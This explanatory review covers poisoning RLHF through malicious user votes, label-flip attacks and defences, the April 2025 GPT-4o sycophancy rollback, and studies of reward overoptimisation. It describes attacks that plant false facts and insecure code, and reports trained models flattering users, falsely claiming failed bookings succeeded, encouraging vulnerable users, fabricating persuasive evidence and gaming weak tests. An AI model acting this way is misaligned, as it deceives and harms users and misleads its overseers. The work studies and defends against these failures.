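Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who can only type prompts and vote answers up or down. The model writes every answer, and the developer later trains it on all users' votes. The attacker can vote only for answers the model gives, but this is a weaker restriction than it seems because users can steer the model with their prompts. In the study, the attacker's prompts lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, and the attacker votes for it. The researchers wanted to know whether training on these votes would also change what the model told people who asked an ordinary question.

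The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, with Qwen 2.5-7B, another model of that size, used to check the results. Most of the tests trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method related to DPO that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of pairs. The usual training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. At one vote a minute, a person could cast 200 votes in under three and a half hours.

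One attack planted false claims about animals that don't exist, such as the "wag". Given a statement that treated the animal as real and one that did not, the original model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. When the attacker could write training examples directly, the rate was 97%.

Another attack planted false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the US stock market. The share of cases in which the model chose the false news rose from 34% to 81%. The high starting rate suggests that such a small model was often guessing. The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the data. With only 100 false votes among 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push the model in the same direction,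 while honest votes on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and so don't cancel them.

The third attack taught the model to write insecure code that skips the check that a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model picked the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, but it wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Such code runs normally, so a programmer who only checks whether it works won't notice the problem.

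The false facts and false news hardly affected the model's answers to open questions. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were false, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to shift a model from one familiar behaviour to another than to make it contradict facts it has learned. If so, coding assistants are an easier target than chatbots that answer factual questions, because the same coding task can often be done in a secure or an insecure way.

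### How close this comes to real training

In these experiments, a script rather than people assembled the prompts, answers and votes, as if the model had given the false answer when prompted. This shortcut is reasonable because models often do give the false answer when prompted. In a separate test, Qwen did so in 47% of attempts, Zephyr in 68% and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%.

The training is less realistic. KTO trained the model directly on the raw votes, whereas a provider might filter them or first train a reward model, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x. The results also depended heavily on the training method. With DPO, the false claims about animals appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The figure for multiple-choice answers had reached 65% with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

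It is also unclear how the attack would scale. If only the number of false votes matters, 100 might be enough even among ten million honest ones. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share. Hillel and colleagues cite this result, but their own tests stop at 10,000 honest examples and don't show whether later rounds of honest feedback would undo the damage.

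All of this evidence comes from models the researchers trained themselves. Hillel and colleagues warned major providers about the weakness but did not document an attack on a deployed model. Campaigns of false votes have been documented against spam filters, including the ones against Gmail. A successful attack on a chatbot might be hard to recognise, since a planted falsehood looks like any other mistake the model makes.

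### How many labels an attacker needs

Suppose 100 of a million preference pairs compare secure with insecure code, and annotators preferred the secure version in all 100. If these pairs are alike and the rest don't affect the choice between secure and insecure code, an attacker who flips 51 of them makes training favour insecure code. An attacker who can only add pairs needs 101, because the honest labels stay in the data. But if all million pairs supported the same preference, such as one for polite answers, an attacker would need 500,001 flips or 1,000,001 additions to reverse it.

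Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out the general effect of flipping a preference label under DPO. They assume a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, so training changes only the weights. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability p of being preferred, the original label pulls the model towards that answer with strength 1 − p, and the flipped label pulls it towards the other answer with strength p. The total change is 1, whatever the model has learned so far. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. This shift is fixed for each pair, so an attacker who has the dataset can calculate it before training begins.

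To make the model settle on a chosen behaviour, the flips have to cancel the pull that the honest data would exert on a model that behaved that way. Let G be the strength of that pull. No single flip can shift it by more than 2β, so the attacker needs at least

G / (2β)

flips, which is 50 if G is 10 and β is 0.1. The attacker will need more if the available shifts point in different directions. Let B be the largest shift from any one flip, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for parallel ones. Yang and colleagues prove that K flips cannot fully cancel the pull if

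G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

If G is ten times B, the attacker needs at least 100 flips when μ = 0, at least 28 when μ = 0.1 and at least 10 when μ = 1. These are lower bounds, so an attack with that many flips may still be impossible. In a large dataset the bound will usually be close to 10, because two near-duplicate pairs are enough to bring μ close to 1.

Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues use approximate searches. In tests on the SHP dataset, they looked for 7 flips among 50 pairs and for 10 among 401. The searches could find the right pairs, and in the smaller test the model trained on the flipped labels ended up about 19 times as far from its clean version as from the target. However, they had built each target from a known set of flips, so a small solution always existed. The tests don't show how many flips an attacker would need to produce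 a behaviour of their own choosing. This attacker also has far more power than a chatbot user, who can't see the dataset or change other people's labels.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study attackers who can only add pairs but can write them as they like. They use the same simplified model. If there is no honest data, the number of pairs needed to poison DPO is about

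λD² / 0.28,

where D is the distance between the original model and the target, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original. With λ = 0.01 and D = 10, four pairs are enough.

Nika and colleagues prove that when there is honest data, an attacker can succeed with a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the amount of that data. The proof shows that this number is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, although Yang and colleagues describe it as the number an attacker needs. The corresponding lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of honest pairs. With 1,000 honest pairs in the example, the bound is 4 − 1,000, which is negative and so doesn't rule out an attack of any size.

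The two papers are therefore compatible. An attacker may need a very large number of pairs to reverse a preference that runs through the whole dataset, but only a few to change the model's behaviour on a subject that hardly any honest pairs cover. This fits the finding that adding 10,000 unrelated examples did not weaken the effect of 100 false votes.

### Training on labels that may be false

A developer can calculate the same fixed shifts as the attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses them for defence. The size of a shift depends on how different the two answers are, but not on which one won, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false to rank all pairs by how much harm a flip could do. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the developer removes the K highest-ranked pairs ("trimming") or gives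 them less weight ("soft trimming").

Suppose there are N pairs. Let S be the sum of the K largest possible shifts, and s the next largest. With trimming, the average pull on the model differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(S + Ks)/N + Ks/(N − K).

The first term accounts for the harm from discarding honest labels, and the second for flips among the pairs that remain. With 1,000 pairs, K = 100, S = 150 and s = 1, the total is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. By the same reasoning, though, 100 flips can shift ordinary DPO by at most S/N, or 0.15. The formula therefore sets an upper limit on the damage but does not show that trimming reduces it, and Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee does not establish which method is better.

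They also prove a limit on how far the trained model can drift, however long training lasts and whichever K labels the attacker flips. The proof assumes the simplified model and training that stays within a bounded region. The developer must also know an upper limit on the number of flips, because the guarantee no longer holds if K is set too low, while setting it too high discards honest data unnecessarily.

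The main tests used 160,000 pairs from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, which the paper describes as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The model uses 384 features of each text to rank existing answers, and doesn't write any. The table shows how far its preferences ended up from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the preferences are identical.

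| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on the highest-ranked pairs | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Correction for random flips | about 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

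Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, leaving about 27,800 false labels among the remaining 112,000, which lowered the noise rate only from 30% to 25%. It also removed about 27,800 honest pairs.

Chowdhury and colleagues' correction was the best method for random flips and the worst for targeted ones. At a flip rate of 30%, it divides by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, which makes the effect of every flip 2.5 times as large. The effects of random flips largely cancel out, but those of targeted flips add up, so a developer who treats an attack as ordinary noise can make its effect much worse.

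WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for data that differ from the training set, came closest to clean DPO under the targeted attack. But they deviated from it almost as much when no labels were false, so they probably resist false labels partly by learning less from all labels. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. Under the targeted attack, the penalty reduced the deviation to 0.130 on its own and to 0.118 with trimming, so most of the reduction came from the penalty.

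Yang and colleagues also tried smaller attacks on SHP and two other datasets. Trimming plus the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. At any large provider, one user's few hundred votes would be a far smaller share of the labels. The test also averages over 5,000 prompts, so it could miss a planted falsehood about a single subject.

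Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, a September paper, consider a system that learns while it acts. After each attempt, a person compares the result with a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees the answer can flip up to C of these comparisons. A false label does the most harm when it concerns behaviour the system knows little about. Their method measures this uncertainty, u, before it receives the label, and gives the comparison a weight of

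min(1, χ/u),

where χ is a chosen limit. Each flip can then add at most χ to the margin of error that the system allows for, whichever comparison the adversary picks.

The system tries to improve the worst share α of its results rather than the average. Ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms, its regret over T attempts is at most about

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features, and κ is lower when people's choices reveal less about the quality of the results. The damage grows in proportion to the number of flips. If the system focuses on its worst fifth of results, α is 0.2 and the term for flips is five times as large as for a system that cares only about the average. The proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of known features, that the system can plan perfectly and that it knows an upper limit on C.

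Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with nine options and four outcomes, not on a language model. With 20 flips in 6,000 attempts, its average total regret was 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with about 5,400 to 5,500 for a robust method without the weights. A method that assumed honest feedback could have lower regret over this period because it allowed for less error and explored less. But with 80 flips, its margin of error failed to cover the truth in every trial.

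### Defences outside the training formula

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences. Providers could adapt several from spam filtering, and the study's results help show where each would fall short.

Capping each user's influence follows the same idea that Dekel and Shamir tested. If a provider trained on at most ten votes per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to cast 100 false votes, which would cost $30 at the $3 a month per account that Selvam and colleagues assumed for Community Notes. A limit of one vote per account would raise the cost to $300, which is still cheap for anyone with a financial motive, so the cap depends on strict checks of new accounts. Ju and colleagues tested a related defence, removing users whose labels look wrong, and found that it failed against trolls who wrote deceptive messages. A provider could instead limit how much all votes on one narrow subject,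 combined, can change the model. This would be harder to get around with extra accounts, but it would also delay the correction of a real mistake that many users had reported.

Provenance checks examine where a vote and the answer it rates came from. One check could ignore votes on answers whose content the user had supplied in the prompt. It should catch many of the attack examples in the study, although the study did not test it. It would also discard honest votes on translations, summaries and edits, where the user always supplies the content.

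A provider can also keep a set of comparisons from trusted raters and test each new model on them before release. Like RONI, the similar defence for SpamBayes, this test can miss a narrowly focused attack. When Hillel and colleagues wrote false facts directly into the training data, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. To catch such an attack, the trusted set has to cover its subject. This is easiest for code, where a program can search the model's answers for known security flaws. For factual claims, the provider could ask the old and new models about subjects that received many recent votes, and have people review the answers that changed.

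A delay before training mainly gives people time to review the votes. Waiting for more feedback on other subjects is unlikely to help, since 10,000 honest examples did not outweigh 100 false votes. But a delay helps against false news even if nobody suspects an attack, because a week later anyone can look up whether the stock market fell by 9%.

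## Models that learn to please their raters

A language model can exploit its raters without an attacker's help. Training makes the model more likely to give answers people approve of, and people sometimes approve of flattery, false confidence or mistakes they can't detect. OpenAI released a model with this problem to ChatGPT users in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

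The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in the signals' weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while users' votes score it 2 points above. Training favours the flattering answer once the votes have more than a third of the total weight.

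OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a test that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the votes contributed. It's also unclear whether training on them was new. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a normal part of training and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the update to be the first to use a reward based on these votes. He considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

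OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks also did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

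The trial with users could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly repeated the signal OpenAI had used in training. SpamOrHam's votes had the same limitation when they were used to test filters trained on those same votes.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional trial phase before some releases, more weight on long-term satisfaction, and a choice of default personalities. The first three measures use evidence that doesn't depend on users' approval. A choice of personalities might give that approval more influence, because some users would choose the one that flatters them.

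### How much people like agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They compared the models with people on three sets of questions:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. The models' average was 48% higher.
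- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the author's behaviour 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 descriptions of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, they did so 47% of the time.

The paper's main figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of these three numbers. If so, it means 49 percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by definition.

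Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The supportive chatbot made them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that when participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

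People nevertheless preferred the supportive answers. According to The Decoder, they rated these answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They often described the flattering models as objective or fair. Neither a more neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgment.

The study measured intentions after a single exchange, all the participants lived in the United States, and no condition was truly neutral, so it doesn't show how much harm flattery does over months of use. But the preference for flattery is what matters for training, and even a slight preference can have a large effect. RLHF and DPO amplify it by the power 1/β, as in the example of short and detailed answers. Suppose that people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, and that half of the model's answers were flattering before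 training. At β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer become

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 to 1,

so 88% of the answers would flatter the user. At β = 0.05 the figure would be 98%.

### Why more raters don't help

If raters make independent mistakes, a developer can ask more of them and average the results. This doesn't work for an error that they share. Suppose a candid answer is really 0.3 points better than a flattering one, but flattery adds 0.5 points to every rater's score. Each rater also makes a random error in comparing the two, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of n raters then puts the flattering answer ahead by

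−0.3 + 0.5 + random error,

where the random error has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The table shows the chance that the flattering answer wins, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Raters | Raters who like flattery | Raters who don't care about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 44% |
| 25 | 69% | 23% |
| 100 | 84% | 7% |
| 400 | 98% | 0.1% |

When raters share a bias, adding more of them only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Estimating each rater's reliability would make matters worse, because a method like Dawid and Skene's treats agreement with other raters as a sign of accuracy and would give less weight to the few who resist flattery.

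Different raters can help if they don't share the bias. The Reddit voters in the study by Cheng and colleagues had no stake in the conflicts they judged, and they found fault with people whom the models often supported. A developer could ask strangers, instead of the person who received the advice, to rate it. But disinterested raters still have other weaknesses, such as too little time to check a long answer.

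### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when raters can't easily check answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers, who knew the correct results, paid evaluators more for accurate judgments and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

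For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another using a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
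|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers' accuracy barely improved. With the first reward model, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

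The trained models' wrong answers came with more persuasive made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The models' programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

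When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the answers did become more accurate, and the wrong ones fooled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than a fault in the training procedure. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance in this study.

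The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, since the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests and gained nothing by handling difficult cases. Wen and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that this reward predicted people's judgments almost as well as one evaluator's judgments predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The result for Chatbot Arena votes is harder to dismiss, because developers do use such votes. More time might have helped the evaluators, though raters on public sites often spend even less time.

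### Training on simulated users

Unlike paid raters, who usually tell a model nothing about themselves, users reveal a great deal, so a model can learn to behave differently with different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment on real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

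The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which then approved or disapproved of its answers. The researchers trained it on these votes with KTO, a method for learning from votes on single answers, and repeated the process with the updated model. Hillel and colleagues later used KTO to study malicious feedback, but nobody in this experiment was trying to corrupt the model.

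Harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings:

- Users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent approved of encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed because of a technical error, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards.
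- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the user's opinion was.

A setting in which every user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so the researchers also tested the model with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users fell. The model could recognise vulnerable users from background notes about their character, and the result held even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

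Even a small minority of users can teach a model to treat them differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that encourages the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets 100%. Honest votes from the majority don't correct this, because the model can distinguish their conversations from those of vulnerable users.

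Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding examples from ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model learned to discourage people from booking instead of lying to them, which is harder to detect. In other settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations the filter let through.

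Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as before training. An average over typical conversations will miss behaviour that depends on a rare kind of user.

Both 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards, with seven billion parameters in Wen and colleagues' experiment and at most 27 billion in Williams and colleagues'. Later evidence from real users supports one of their premises. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined votes on conversations with Claude that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. Users rated these conversations favourably, at least in the short term. The votes applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The study also didn't train a model on the votes, so the evidence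 that models learn to target vulnerable users still comes only from simulations.

### Where true quality peaks

Training can over-optimise a reward model even when the raters are never wrong, because the reward model only approximates their judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models.

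They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the original. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. True quality, counted from the original model's average, then follows

R = d(α − βd).

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β of DPO. The α term represents the initial gain from optimisation, and the β term the growing loss of quality from exploiting the reward model's errors. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, and its value there is α²/(4β).

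The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. It assumes that the measured reward equals d, because Gao and colleagues found that the smaller models' scores rose roughly in proportion to d. The distance d is calculated from n using the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
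| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 148 answers to 60,000 raises the measured reward by 58% and lowers true quality by a third. A developer who sees only the measured reward would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using only data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

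For reinforcement learning they found a different formula,

R = d(α − β log d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, where true quality is 1.36. At d = 7.39 the whole gain has disappeared, although the measured reward would be 2.7 times as high as at the peak. Larger reward models had a lower β. Reducing it by a tenth, to 0.45, would move the peak to d = 3.39 and raise the best quality to 1.53.

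Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, but true quality keeps rising. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of each increase in the score would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length is useful.

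DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

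Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the possible gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K is no more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving further than K = 8.7 from the original model can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would increase it to 11, and the largest possible gain by only 12%.

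This limit is the same for noisy labels as for perfect ones, although noise can make it harder to approach. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues treat the rater's judgment as the truth, so their formula does not cover errors in the rater's preferences.

### Robust reward models or fresh labels

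In 2023 FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued that RLHF needs reward models that can withstand attack. Training a language model in effect attacks the reward model, because it searches for answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. The opposing view is that fresh human labels can correct such exploits fast enough. When the model starts to produce bad answers with high scores, raters mark them down, and the next reward model learns from those labels.

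Gao and colleagues' formula gives some support to fresh labels. If the developer divides the training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, true quality becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example where one round of training to d = 7.39 lost the whole gain, four rounds covering the same total distance would leave quality at 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption with repeated rounds, and they warn that adding rounds must stop helping at some point.

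This approach handles rare exploits poorly. If one answer in 10,000 exploits the reward model, and the developer collects 5,000 new pairs, there is a 37% chance that none contains an example. Even if one does, a single comparison may not change the reward model much. Raters can correct a common fault, such as excessive length, much more easily. A developer can improve the odds of finding a rare exploit by choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano proposed for predictors. A robust reward model is therefore most valuable where exploits are rare or where a single bad answer can do serious harm.

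Neither fresh feedback nor a more robust reward model works when the raters prefer the wrong answer. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round and used no separate reward model that could have been at fault, yet the harmful behaviour grew more extreme as training continued. A perfectly robust reward model would only have predicted the same votes more accurately. To correct such errors, a developer needs information that the raters lack, such as a complete set of tests for a program or the airline's record of whether a booking exists.
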